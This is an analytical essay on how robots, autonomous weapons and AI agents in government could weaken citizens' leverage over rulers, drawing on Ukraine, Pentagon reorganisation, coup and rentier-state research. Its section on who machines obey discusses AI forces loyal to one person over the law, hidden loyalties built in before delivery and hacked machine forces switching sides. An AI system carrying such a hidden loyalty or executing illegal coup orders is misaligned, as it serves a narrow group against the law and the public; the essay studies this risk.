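The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how much of a soldier's work machines can take over. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions by ground robots in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Most were simple supply runs, though the robots also evacuate the wounded, lay mines and attack Russian positions. Drones of all kinds cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand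 AI and drone capabilities*.

Ukraine's Third Army Corps set out to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. Its deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, says it has already cut its front-line infantry by 30%. In Novyny.LIVE's *Третий армейский корпус на 30 % сократил присутствие людей на нуле*, he estimates machines could eventually do about 70% of an infantryman's tasks. He doubts they will ever do all of them, because soldiers have to watch over the front line and operate the robots.

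These figures are impressive, but they barely raise the automation share. The corps has moved soldiers out of the trenches, and some of them now operate the machines and can still refuse orders.

Autonomy is arriving more slowly. In November 2026 a Ukrainian regiment announced that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without operator intervention, which it called a world first. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a 3D model of it, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot*. The robot found its way and avoided obstacles, a much more limited task than deciding whom to shoot.

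The same month, Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Russia's ground robots are vulnerable too. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of them in 2026, although its own General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022. Ukraine also says these losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). An army can do this only while it has people in reserve, so a ruler who had dismissed them would be taking a considerable risk.

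The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which will join eleven existing combatant commands. U.S. Southern Command had set up a smaller body with a similar name in April. Two interim leaders are to run the new command for its first year while the Pentagon selects a commander, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each of the armed services will also form its own component.

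The Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, and the group had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In *Autonomous Warfare*, the Pentagon's innovation unit (DIU) describes competitions to "substitute machines, fires and electrons for our troops in harm's way". American policy still requires a senior official to approve the use of lethal autonomous systems.

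Ukraine is automating because it is short of soldiers and wants to keep the ones it has alive, and the United States is automating to prepare for foreign wars. Neither intends to use the machines against crowds at home. This fits the version of the argument in which no ruler plots against the public. A government could acquire most of what it needed to suppress an uprising, including the factories, the software and the trained operators, for reasons its citizens strongly support.

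The best-known police cases are older, and all involve remotely controlled machines. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. In 2018, Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters at the Gaza border fence. That year, police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls ahead of officers, and other American departments have since done the same. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in 2022 to let police kill with robots in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after public outcry.

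A drone can watch, gas or kill people, but it can't handcuff them. In Ukraine, robots have taken Russian soldiers prisoner, according to InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026). But a soldier who surrenders is cooperating with the machine, and much police work involves people who won't cooperate.

### Does war resist automation?

Jon Lindsay doubts that armies can automate very far. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written during the early excitement over ChatGPT, he argues that AI automates prediction, but that decisions also require data that resemble the situation at hand and judgement about what is worth doing. Companies can supply both because they work under stable laws, repeat the same tasks millions of times and broadly agree on what counts as success.

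War is a difficult setting for AI because wars are rare, each differs from the last, and the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour. Governments and generals also disagree about what they are trying to achieve. Lindsay expects AI to work best in the military tasks that most resemble office work, such as logistics and personnel. Even there, people would have to keep repairing and adapting the systems, so he concludes that AI will make armies more reliant on people. He thinks armies of fully autonomous robots may be impossible.

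Some of Lindsay's argument is out of date. He described artificial general intelligence as science fiction and treated AI as a tool for narrow predictions, but current systems can plan and carry out long tasks. His point about the enemy holds up better. A more capable system can still fail when an opponent does something that neither its designers nor its training prepared it for. Ukrainian robots faced such an opponent when they ran into Russian drones.

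The part of Lindsay's argument that matters most for revolution is an exception he makes near the end. If AI works best where institutions are strong, it suits a government policing its own population much better than one fighting a foreign war. The state already has the records and cameras, and its leaders agree that they want to stay in power. He calls this "great news for authoritarians". So someone who accepts his whole case against robot armies could still worry about robot police.

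The exception probably applies better to quiet years than to a crisis. A mass uprising is rare, surprises nearly everyone and divides the government over how to respond, so it resembles the wars in which Lindsay expects AI to perform poorly. A system trained on a decade of small demonstrations would have little relevant data if half a million people turned up.

### Who would the machines obey?

Someone has to decide whose orders an autonomous weapon follows. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines that decision for AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. The paper uses *singular loyalty* to mean that an AI workforce obeys one person or a small group over the law or the institution it serves.

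In one scenario, tension with a rival power leads a country to buy robots that replace its soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. Developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which should prevail when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that help with a coup, even if nobody involved in the purchase wanted this.

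Developers could train an AI soldier to refuse illegal orders, and it might do so more consistently than human soldiers, who often shoot when they shouldn't. If so, automation would strengthen the check on rulers.

A programmer would have to decide in advance when a machine should refuse an order, a question human officers have never settled. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that follows when a senior American commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force at home. If lawyers can't agree on what a general should do in that case, there is no accepted rule to put into a machine. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect people to be reluctant to let weapons make such judgements. Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and its operators were responsible for making sure those instructions were legal. If armies remove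 the operators and keep that design, nobody will check whether the instructions are legal.

Armies have reason to be careful, since a weapon that misunderstands its orders endangers its own side, but competition may lead them to hurry. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect millions of AI researchers to speed up military technology so much that any army that waits will fall behind. In a war scare, the risk of a coup would be easy to dismiss as speculation next to the obvious danger of a rival's new weapons. The evidence so far partly supports this. Ukraine's robot missions quadrupled in nine months under the pressure of war, but those robots mostly carry supplies, and a country might rush to adopt cargo robots while remaining cautious about autonomous weapons.

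### Changing sides

Soldiers can also abandon a ruler together. In January 2011, the Tunisian army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, defied President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's orders to help the overwhelmed police, and Ben Ali fled the country. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) explains why a capable army might do this even if it has no wish to rule. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers can let the ruler fall and keep their careers. Only a movement radical enough to threaten the whole elite gives them a strong reason to defend the ruler.

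A crowd could not win over a robot. It has no career to protect, so a promise that the army would keep its place under the next government would not sway it, and it would have no relatives among the protesters.

Someone could still make a machine force change sides by hacking it or by building in a hidden loyalty before delivery. Thousands of machines that run the same software might all switch at once, whereas human soldiers usually defect piecemeal. Loyal units can sometimes contain a piecemeal mutiny, as they did in Kyiv in 1905.

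The argument can hold even if a ruler automates only part of the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most try to end up on the winning side. If plotters can convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded, it will succeed, even if most soldiers privately preferred the old government. Davidson suggests that 10% of the forces might be enough if the other 90% did nothing.

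That 10% is an illustration, and it doesn't carry over directly to uprisings. Soldiers who do nothing help the plotters in a coup, but in an uprising they usually help the crowd. A ruler facing an uprising therefore needs enough loyal forces to defeat the crowd without help from the rest.

A smaller force of loyal machines might still help the ruler by making human soldiers more obedient. If soldiers know that several thousand machines will keep fighting whatever happens, they will think the government less likely to fall, and fewer of them will risk refusing orders. The point of no return could therefore come well before full automation.

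### Numbers, cost and a hostile population

Rulers have also run out of people to send against protesters. Police and internal security agencies do the everyday work of repression, but Svolik (2012) argues in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* that they lack the personnel, equipment and training to suppress an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. Dictators therefore have to call on the army as a last resort. A small reinforcement is sometimes enough, as in Bahrain in 2011, when 1,200 Saudi troops saved the monarchy.

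With robots, the size of a force would depend mainly on money and factories. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite an estimate from Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once production expands. About $3.80 of the $18 is for the robot itself, assuming it costs $100,000 and works around the clock for three years. Maintenance doubles that, electricity adds three cents, and running the AI adds perhaps $10.

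For the lower figure, Todd assumes that each doubling of production cuts the price by 20%, as happened with solar panels. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in output, would lower the price to around $10,000. The cost of running the AI would become negligible within six years if algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year. The robot would then cost about 80 cents an hour.

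At $18 an hour, running 100,000 robots continuously would cost about $16 billion a year, which only a rich state could afford. At $1 an hour, it would cost less than $900 million. Each robot would work as many hours as about four soldiers on a 40-hour week, so the force would be equivalent to more than 400,000 people.

These are rough estimates for machines that don't yet exist. Todd wrote in January 2025 that robots barely had the dexterity of a toddler, and the estimates assume robots that can truly replace human workers. Reliability is another obstacle. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that a factory whose robots work 99% of the time loses about five hours a month, and that many industrial customers want 99.99%. A riot is much harder on a machine than a factory floor. But a ruler who doesn't mind injuring people by mistake could accept robots that are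 too unreliable for factories.

Even a large and cheap robot force might struggle to control a hostile population. *Ghost in the Machine*, an essay on unmanned war, argues that only large numbers of foot soldiers can control a situation on the ground. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used about 600,000 troops to subdue Czechoslovakia in 1968, roughly one for every 24 people there. That was four times as many troops as Vladimir Putin first sent into Ukraine, a far larger country. The essay also lists failed or doubtful predictions, including a British analyst's 2017 forecast that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025.

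Experience at the front supports the essay. The commander of a Ukrainian robot platoon, call sign Bars, says in Novyny.LIVE's *Роботи замість піхоти* that holding a position without an infantryman is still impossible. Occupying a city is even harder, because soldiers have to search homes, run checkpoints and tell a shopkeeper from a rebel.

But a ruler facing an uprising may not need to do all of this. Most of the population stays at home during even the largest protests, and the government's survival can depend on holding a few squares, roads and buildings for a few weeks. Machines that could only keep people out of those places, by killing them if necessary, might be enough for the ruler to outlast a demonstration. They would be much less useful against a general strike, because they could not make people go to work.

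So the objection about numbers is a strong argument that robots could not govern a country by force, but it is weaker against the claim that they could keep a government in power through a brief crisis.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have always had reason to fear their protectors, because a force strong enough to defeat a ruler's enemies can also defeat the ruler. Political scientists call this the *guardianship dilemma*. According to figures cited in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

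Some dictators deal with this by keeping the army weak. Ben Ali and his predecessor in Tunisia kept theirs small, poorly equipped and out of politics. This protected them from their generals, but when the police were overwhelmed there was nobody to save the regime. Others rely on the army and make concessions to it. The Egyptian and Syrian armies gained their own businesses and a privileged place in the state. In extreme cases, the army ends up controlling the government. In 1936 Cuba's president, Miguel Mariano Gómez, vetoed a bill that expanded the army's role in rural schools, and the army chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him.

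Svolik quotes David Hume, who observed in 1741 that an emperor might drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". If the guards were obedient machines, a ruler could have a strong force without bargaining with it.

The public would lose less than it might seem if soldiers lost their leverage, because soldiers mostly use it for themselves. Batista, for example, threatened a coup in Cuba to serve his own interests rather than those of voters. But the public has benefited when an army that felt little stake in the ruler stood aside, as Tunisia's did, and automation would remove that possibility too.

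McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the traditional dilemma is as severe as it looks. Their model helps to show what automation would change. Let m be the army's strength, measured against the ruler's own guards, whose strength is 1. If the general is as competent as the ruler, a coup succeeds with probability m/(m + 1). Whoever is in charge of the army must then face some other threat of strength T, such as an invasion or a rebellion, and defeats it with probability m/(m + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving the present ruler is worth b, defeat is worth nothing, and attempting a coup costs c. The general gains from a coup if

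m/(m + T) × [m/(m + 1) − b] > c.

Suppose m is 3, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. If T is 1, the left side is about 0.26, and the general should attempt a coup. If T is 9, it falls to about 0.09, and he should stay loyal, because he would probably lose the country soon after taking it. A serious threat can therefore make a strong army safer for the ruler. The ruler is in danger when the army was built for a threat of 9 and the general knows the threat is really 1.

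The model assumes that the general gets nothing if the other threat wins. That assumption fits an invasion better than the moderate uprisings Paine has in mind, after which officers often keep their jobs.

If machines obey the ruler alone, there is no general to make this calculation, and the dilemma disappears. But if an officer or an official controls them, c is likely to fall, because that person no longer has to recruit fellow conspirators who might refuse or inform. If c falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example, the coup becomes worthwhile even when T is 9, so the external threat no longer keeps the commander loyal. Automation could therefore solve the guardianship dilemma if the ruler really controls the machines, but make it worse if the ruler is wrong about having control. The engineers and suppliers who keep the machines running pose the same problem.

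The transition may be dangerous for rulers as well. An army that expects to be replaced has a reason to act while it still has some power. *Contracting on Violence* (Svolik 2013) finds that military intervention in politics is most likely at intermediate levels of mass threat, when rulers depend on their armies enough to bargain with them but not enough to give in to every demand. Partial automation might push some governments into this middle range by making soldiers less necessary without making them harmless. If so, a ruler who automates to protect against an uprising would first face a period of greater danger from the army.

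### Drones in the hands of rebels

Cheap drones also arm the state's opponents. Hegseth said in September 2026 that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons. Islamic State had already dropped grenades from hobby drones on Iraqi troops in Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, rebels used large numbers of modified commercial drones to help overrun army bases in late 2023. Syrian rebels used home-built drones in the offensive that brought down Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

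If these cases were typical, Noah Smith would have been wrong to predict that drones would leave ordinary people powerless. A weapon that costs a few hundred dollars and takes weeks to master seems very similar to the musket in his account of how the common soldier became powerful.

But Myanmar's army bought drones and jamming equipment on a scale the rebels could not match, and retook some of the lost towns. An advantage that comes from using a cheap product first is hard to keep against a government with a larger budget and friendly suppliers. In Syria, the rebels won less because of drones than because Assad's soldiers no longer wanted to fight. They abandoned their positions within days, which automated forces would not have done.

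Armed rebels have usually tried to exhaust a government by killing its soldiers until the army or the public is unwilling to continue. Robots weaken this pressure because a government that loses them loses money but has no deaths to justify to the public. "We don't need to feel for them," a Ukrainian soldier says of combat robots in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. Lindsay expects that opponents of robot armies will respond by attacking civilians or prolonging the war. A rebel movement that did either could lose the support of the people it claims to represent.

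Cheap drones help even less with the unarmed protests that have won most modern revolutions. If an armed group used drones against the security forces on the protesters' behalf, the remaining human soldiers would have a reason to shoot, and the government would have a reason to replace them with machines.

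## What changes when machines replace civil servants and taxpayers?

The argument also applies to the people who run a government's offices and pay its bills. Officials who dislike an order can refuse it, delay it or leak it. Workers can strike, and taxpayers can withhold money.

Officials can stop a government by refusing to cooperate, but they often don't. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank refused to release money without valid signatures, and a general strike shut the city down. Kapp gave up on the fifth day, although his soldiers had met almost no armed resistance. But he had taken power in a coup and had no established authority for officials to respect. Thirteen years later, most of the German civil service worked for Hitler without much protest.

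### Borrowed eyes and arms

In the 1550s, Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student, asked how one man with two eyes and two hands could rule a million people. He answered in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* that the ruler's subjects supply his spies, soldiers and income. They can therefore free themselves without attacking him: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed."

La Boétie also explained why people keep serving a tyrant. Five or six confidants share the tyrant's profits, and six hundred people profit under them. Those six hundred promote six thousand more, who run the provinces and the finances, and hundreds of thousands below depend on them. He concluded that almost as many people may gain from a tyranny as want to be free of it.

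Officials in such a chain can refuse to serve the ruler, but they also have a reason to defend him. If he replaced six thousand of them with software, six thousand families would no longer have a stake in his survival. He might not need their support if the machines guarding him were reliable, but otherwise he would have made enemies of former supporters.

David Hume reached a similar view two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers depend on opinion, by which he meant people's belief that the government is useful to them and that its claims to power and property are rightful. He thought fear alone could not replace opinion, because a tyrant's own strength can reach only a few people, so he can frighten a nation only if others already obey him.

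AI threatens this step of Hume's argument. His claim that force lies with the many was true because only people could exert force. Obedient machines would let a tyrant control more people without having any opinion of him, and fear alone could then sustain his government.

In the twentieth century, the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent action on the same idea. He argues in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers need resources, sanctions and a bureaucracy, which all depend on the cooperation of particular groups and the general population, and that each group can cut off what it supplies.

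Brian Martin (1989) objected that Sharp's division of society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism, patriarchy and bureaucracy, though he thought Sharp's approach was much more useful to activists than the structural theories. His objection matters for civil servants because an official seldom receives an order to oppress anyone. Thousands of people each process a form, and the harm comes from the combined effect, so no single clerk faces an obvious moment to refuse.

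However, Kulveit and colleagues point out that although the letter of the law may be rigid, the officials who apply it use their judgement. They add that a ruler might want to be rid of that judgement, because AI systems that the ruler really controls won't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

Australia removed some of this discretion from its welfare system without advanced AI. From 2015, the "Robodebt" scheme compared the income that benefit claimants had reported with an average of their annual income, and sent out debt notices largely automatically, where officials had previously checked such cases by hand. Averaging gave wrong answers for people with irregular work, and the scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before the government abandoned the method in 2019. Human oversight had also failed before the scheme began, because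 senior officials let it go ahead after government lawyers warned in 2014 that it would be unlawful.

### Rights in exchange for taxes

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly explained how rulers' dependence on people could turn into rights. He argued that European rulers, almost always preparing for war, needed soldiers and money from populations that resisted giving them. Rulers used force, but they also bargained, and the bargains led to parliaments, courts and eventually public services. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, then had to summon it in 1640 because he could not pay for a war against the Scots. The next year, Parliament made him agree not to dissolve it without its consent.

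States that depended on their people did not always grant them rights. Tilly contrasted trading states such as the Dutch Republic, where rulers had to borrow from merchants, with Russia, where there was little capital to tax and the state took men and grain by force. The merchants got a large share in government, but the serfs got none, even though the Russian state depended on them just as heavily. People gained influence when they could withhold something the state needed and bear the consequences.

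Even without AI, governments have made it harder for people to refuse to pay tax. In the 1940s, the United States and Britain began requiring employers to deduct income tax from wages, so employees can no longer easily refuse to pay it. Refusal still works when the tax arrives as a bill. Millions of people in Britain didn't pay the poll tax introduced in 1989 and 1990, and the government announced in 1991 that it would abolish the tax.

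Automation could go further by making people's taxes unimportant. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

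Here, α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40% of income, the maximum is about 46%. If capital's share rises to 90%, the maximum falls below 10%. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but for any ε the maximum falls to zero as labour's share disappears.

Such a government would have to get most of its money from whoever owned the machines. Tilly's bargain might then continue between the ruler and a few companies. Hume observed that when a group holds much of a country's property and even a small share of power, it easily enlarges that share, as the House of Commons had done. The companies' power would restrain the ruler, but it would not restore the public's influence.

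### Why rulers concede when nobody revolts

People who cannot bargain with their taxes may still be able to threaten a revolt. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this threat in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). Suppose the rich hold a share θ of national income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ and leave the rest to the poor. The poor have 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ afterwards, so they prefer revolution when θ > μ, a condition called the *revolution constraint*. When it holds, the rich must make concessions to prevent a revolution that would leave them with nothing.

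If θ is 0.6 and μ is 0.3, the poor have 40% of national income and would have 70% after a revolution. The rich can prevent a revolution by giving the poor another 30% of national income, in which case the only visible event is a tax reform.

The poor have reason to distrust an offer of money, because the rich can withdraw it once the protests end. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why rulers sometimes gave people the vote and not just money. The vote lets the poor protect their gains after the threat of revolt has passed. But a coup can take the vote away, and automated forces might make coups easier, which would make the vote a less reliable concession.

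In the basic model, a revolution that starts always succeeds. A simple extension, which is not theirs, gives it a probability of success q and assumes that failure leaves the poor with nothing. Revolt then brings them q(1 − μ) on average, and it pays when

q > (1 − θ) / (1 − μ).

With the same numbers, q must exceed 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The concession that the rich need to make shrinks as q falls:

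| Chance that revolt succeeds | Average income share from revolt | Extra share the rich must concede |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 56% | 16% |
| 60% | 42% | 2% |
| 50% | 35% | none |

A ruler who bought enough machines to cut the chance of a successful revolt from 80% to 50% would no longer need to concede anything, even though an uprising would still succeed half the time. So people can lose their bargaining power long before revolution becomes impossible, and a search for that threshold would miss the loss.

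The figure of 0.57 depends heavily on how much income people are assumed to keep after a failed revolt. If they keep half, revolt is worthwhile when q is above 0.4. Nonviolent campaigns since 2010 have succeeded less often than that, yet millions of people joined them. Perhaps they misjudged their chances, or cared about dignity more than income. The model also treats the poor as one person. A single protester hardly changes the outcome but still risks being shot, which should make revolts rarer than the formula implies.

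Automation would change the other two quantities as well. If machines took most jobs and the rich came to hold 90% of income, the poor would have less to lose, and with μ still at 0.3, a one in seven chance of success would be enough to make revolt worthwhile. But if most wealth consisted of data centres that a falling government could wreck or lock, μ might also rise to 0.9, and then the poor would gain nothing even from certain victory. The effect of automation on the incentive to revolt therefore depends largely on whether the machines would keep working for a new owner.

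There is some evidence that rulers make concessions out of fear. Ingesson and colleagues found little sign of this in their data on conscription, but Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found some in England. In 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in southern England smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. Aidt and Franck found that places exposed to these riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Great Reform Act followed in 1832, but it gave the vote mainly to the middle class, and most of the labourers whose machine-breaking had helped bring it about still could not vote.

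### Are oil states a preview?

*Rentier states*, which get most of their income from resources such as oil, already depend little on their taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues treat these states as a small-scale example of what AI could do. If they are right, oil income should make governments less democratic.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for their wealth and several other differences. He proposed three ways oil hinders democracy: it lets governments keep taxes low and hand out benefits, it pays for stronger security forces, and it brings wealth without the kind of workforce that usually demands a say in government. He found at least some support for each.

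But many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with its own past, using records going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian as their resource income rose, and in some tests higher resource income was associated with less authoritarian government.

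Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hides a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Many governments then nationalised their oil, and from around 1980 oil-rich autocracies became less likely to turn democratic than other autocracies. The best reading of the dispute seems to be that oil income helps an autocrat who controls it stay in power, but there is much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies.

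Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived oil wealth. It had governed itself through parliament for decades before companies found large reserves in 1969. The state saves its oil revenue in a fund, aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year, and still taxes its people heavily. Because Norwegian governments have chosen to keep relying on taxes, Norway is poor evidence about what happens when a government stops needing its taxpayers. Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while living largely on oil, but it became an autocracy during and after an oil boom.

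Oil states also need workers. In late 1978, Iran's oil workers went on strike and exports stopped. The Shah relied less on taxes than most rulers, but he needed workers to produce the oil. He left the country in January 1979.

Rulers of oil states also fear revolt. After crowds overthrew the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, Saudi Arabia promised roughly $130 billion in spending on jobs, housing and other benefits. The revolution constraint can explain this spending, but Tilly's bargain can't, because the state collected hardly any tax from its citizens. A state with AI income and loyal machines would lack both reasons to concede, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

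### Would AI income behave like oil?

Like oil, AI could produce a great deal of income from a few sites with few workers. But unlike oil, which stays in the ground where a government can tax it, AI profits can move. Irwin and colleagues expect AI companies to shift profits to low-tax countries, as other digital companies do, just when governments are losing revenue from wages. A few countries might therefore come to resemble Saudi Arabia, but most would be more like its neighbours without oil, with a shrinking tax base and little to replace it. A government that is short of money often has to bargain with others to get it.

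Even in the companies' home countries, the profits are largely private, as oil profits were before nationalisation. A government becomes a rentier only if it taxes those profits or takes them over.

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the units of text and other data that AI models process. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe ten cents for every dollar it charged a customer. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, and the revenue would go to the country where people use the model, so countries without AI companies would benefit. Irwin and colleagues want the tax in place before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

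A token tax would help with the shortage of money, but it is less clear that it would protect citizens' influence. A government funded this way would depend on the use of AI rather than its people's work. It would still need citizens as customers, which would give them some influence as long as they had money to spend. If that money came from the government, they would have very little influence.

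### What governments have automated so far

The most ambitious plan comes from the United Arab Emirates, an oil state, which said in April 2026 that it would move 50% of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister on "autonomous execution and decision-making" and on AI that acts without human intervention. The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI.

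The first four agents, which the government launched in May, were more modest. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), one supports purchasing teams, another checks data for tax audits, and a third gets information to customer service staff faster. The fourth manages IT services and helps technicians solve problems.

The plan's wording has become more cautious too. The strategy the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). It also aims to cut operation times by at least half and to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%. Mira, an agent that will let people request government services in their own words, is due in March 2027.

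A government could meet the 50% target without raising its automation share. If AI did most of the work in half of all procedures but an official had to approve each result, those procedures would all count towards the target even though they still needed a human's consent. Ministers whose performance is judged on adoption also have a reason to be generous about which procedures they count.

Figures from ADNOC, the state oil company, have a similar limitation. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026), its chief executive said in May that the company ran more than 115 AI agents in personnel, finance, procurement and auditing, and that employees had built 3,000 models in daily use. These figures show that employees use AI a great deal, but not how much of the work would continue if they walked out.

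The Emirati government plans to train more than 80,000 federal employees with help from nine technology companies, according to WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026). It has not said that it will replace its staff. In Gulf monarchies, government jobs are also a way to share oil income with citizens, so a ruler has a reason to keep paying officials after machines have taken over their work. Their refusal to work would then do the government no harm, and their salaries would depend on its goodwill.

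Russian ministers have spoken more openly about cuts. In April 2025 the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said AI could "definitely" replace half of the country's officials, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%* (2025). He exempted doctors and teachers. He was giving an opinion, not announcing a plan. A month earlier the prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had said that AI would never replace people and should lead to retraining instead of job losses, as RTVI noted. In July the government stressed that a proposed trial of AI in public service would simplify officials' work, not replace them, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Service* (2025). A state academy had rated the tax service among the departments most ready for AI.

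In June 2026, more than a year after his prediction, Shadaev complained that only a very small share of officials used AI every day, even though powerful tools were free, according to Interfax. His ministry was considering making AI skills a job requirement. In August, a deputy construction minister said that half of business processes in construction, housing and communal services must rely on AI by 2030 (Interfax, *Half of business processes in Russian construction, housing, communal services*, 2026). In October, the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said AI might allow the state to employ fewer people and that his ministry already used it (Life.ru, *ИИ уже работает в Минфине*, 2026).

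There are few measured results, and most come from older systems. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive. Those assistants mostly drafted and summarised text. The agents of 2026 can carry out long sequences of office work, so the trial is a poor guide to what a determined government could now automate.

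Such agents can compare a tax return with other records, draft the resulting letter, answer questions about it and open a file if nobody replies. They work best when records are complete and the case is ordinary. Staff still have to inspect buildings, seize goods from people who won't hand them over, and find out what happened when records are wrong. Someone also has to be accountable for the decisions. The Kazakh official Rostislav Konyashkin gave this as a reason not to appoint digital deputy ministers, according to The Times of Central Asia. He suggested that governments might start discussing handing over some powers once AI is right in 95–97% of cases.

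At 97% accuracy, an office that makes a million decisions a year would get 30,000 wrong. If each took an hour to correct, fewer than twenty full-time officials could handle them all. But nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong, so the office has to check everything or wait for complaints. A ruler who ignored complaints could do without many of the checkers, although he would lose revenue to tax errors and might accidentally stop paying the people who keep him in power.

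Requiring an official's approval is also a weak safeguard if it is only a rule. In 1920, the signature rule kept money from Kapp because people at the central bank insisted on it. Where software can already make a payment and needs only an official's approval, a ruler could abolish that step by decree, and the automated share of the office's work could go from almost none to almost all in a day.

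## Can surveillance stop an uprising before it forms?

A ruler who could stop every uprising before it formed would need few armed machines. No crowds would gather, so it would hardly matter whether soldiers would fire on them. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), the political scientist Rory Truex recalled worrying that the Chinese government had "invented its way out of the problem of revolution".

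Governments tried this long before AI. By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had almost 100,000 employees and perhaps 500,000 informants or more in a country of about 16 million people, according to the think tank CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Few states could recruit so many people, but software can now read messages and follow phones at a fraction of the cost. Yet the Stasi did not save its government, which lost control that autumn as crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and Berlin. The Stasi struggled partly because it had collected more information than its analysts could process, and AI would help with that. But identifying protesters was of little use once hundreds of thousands of people were marching.

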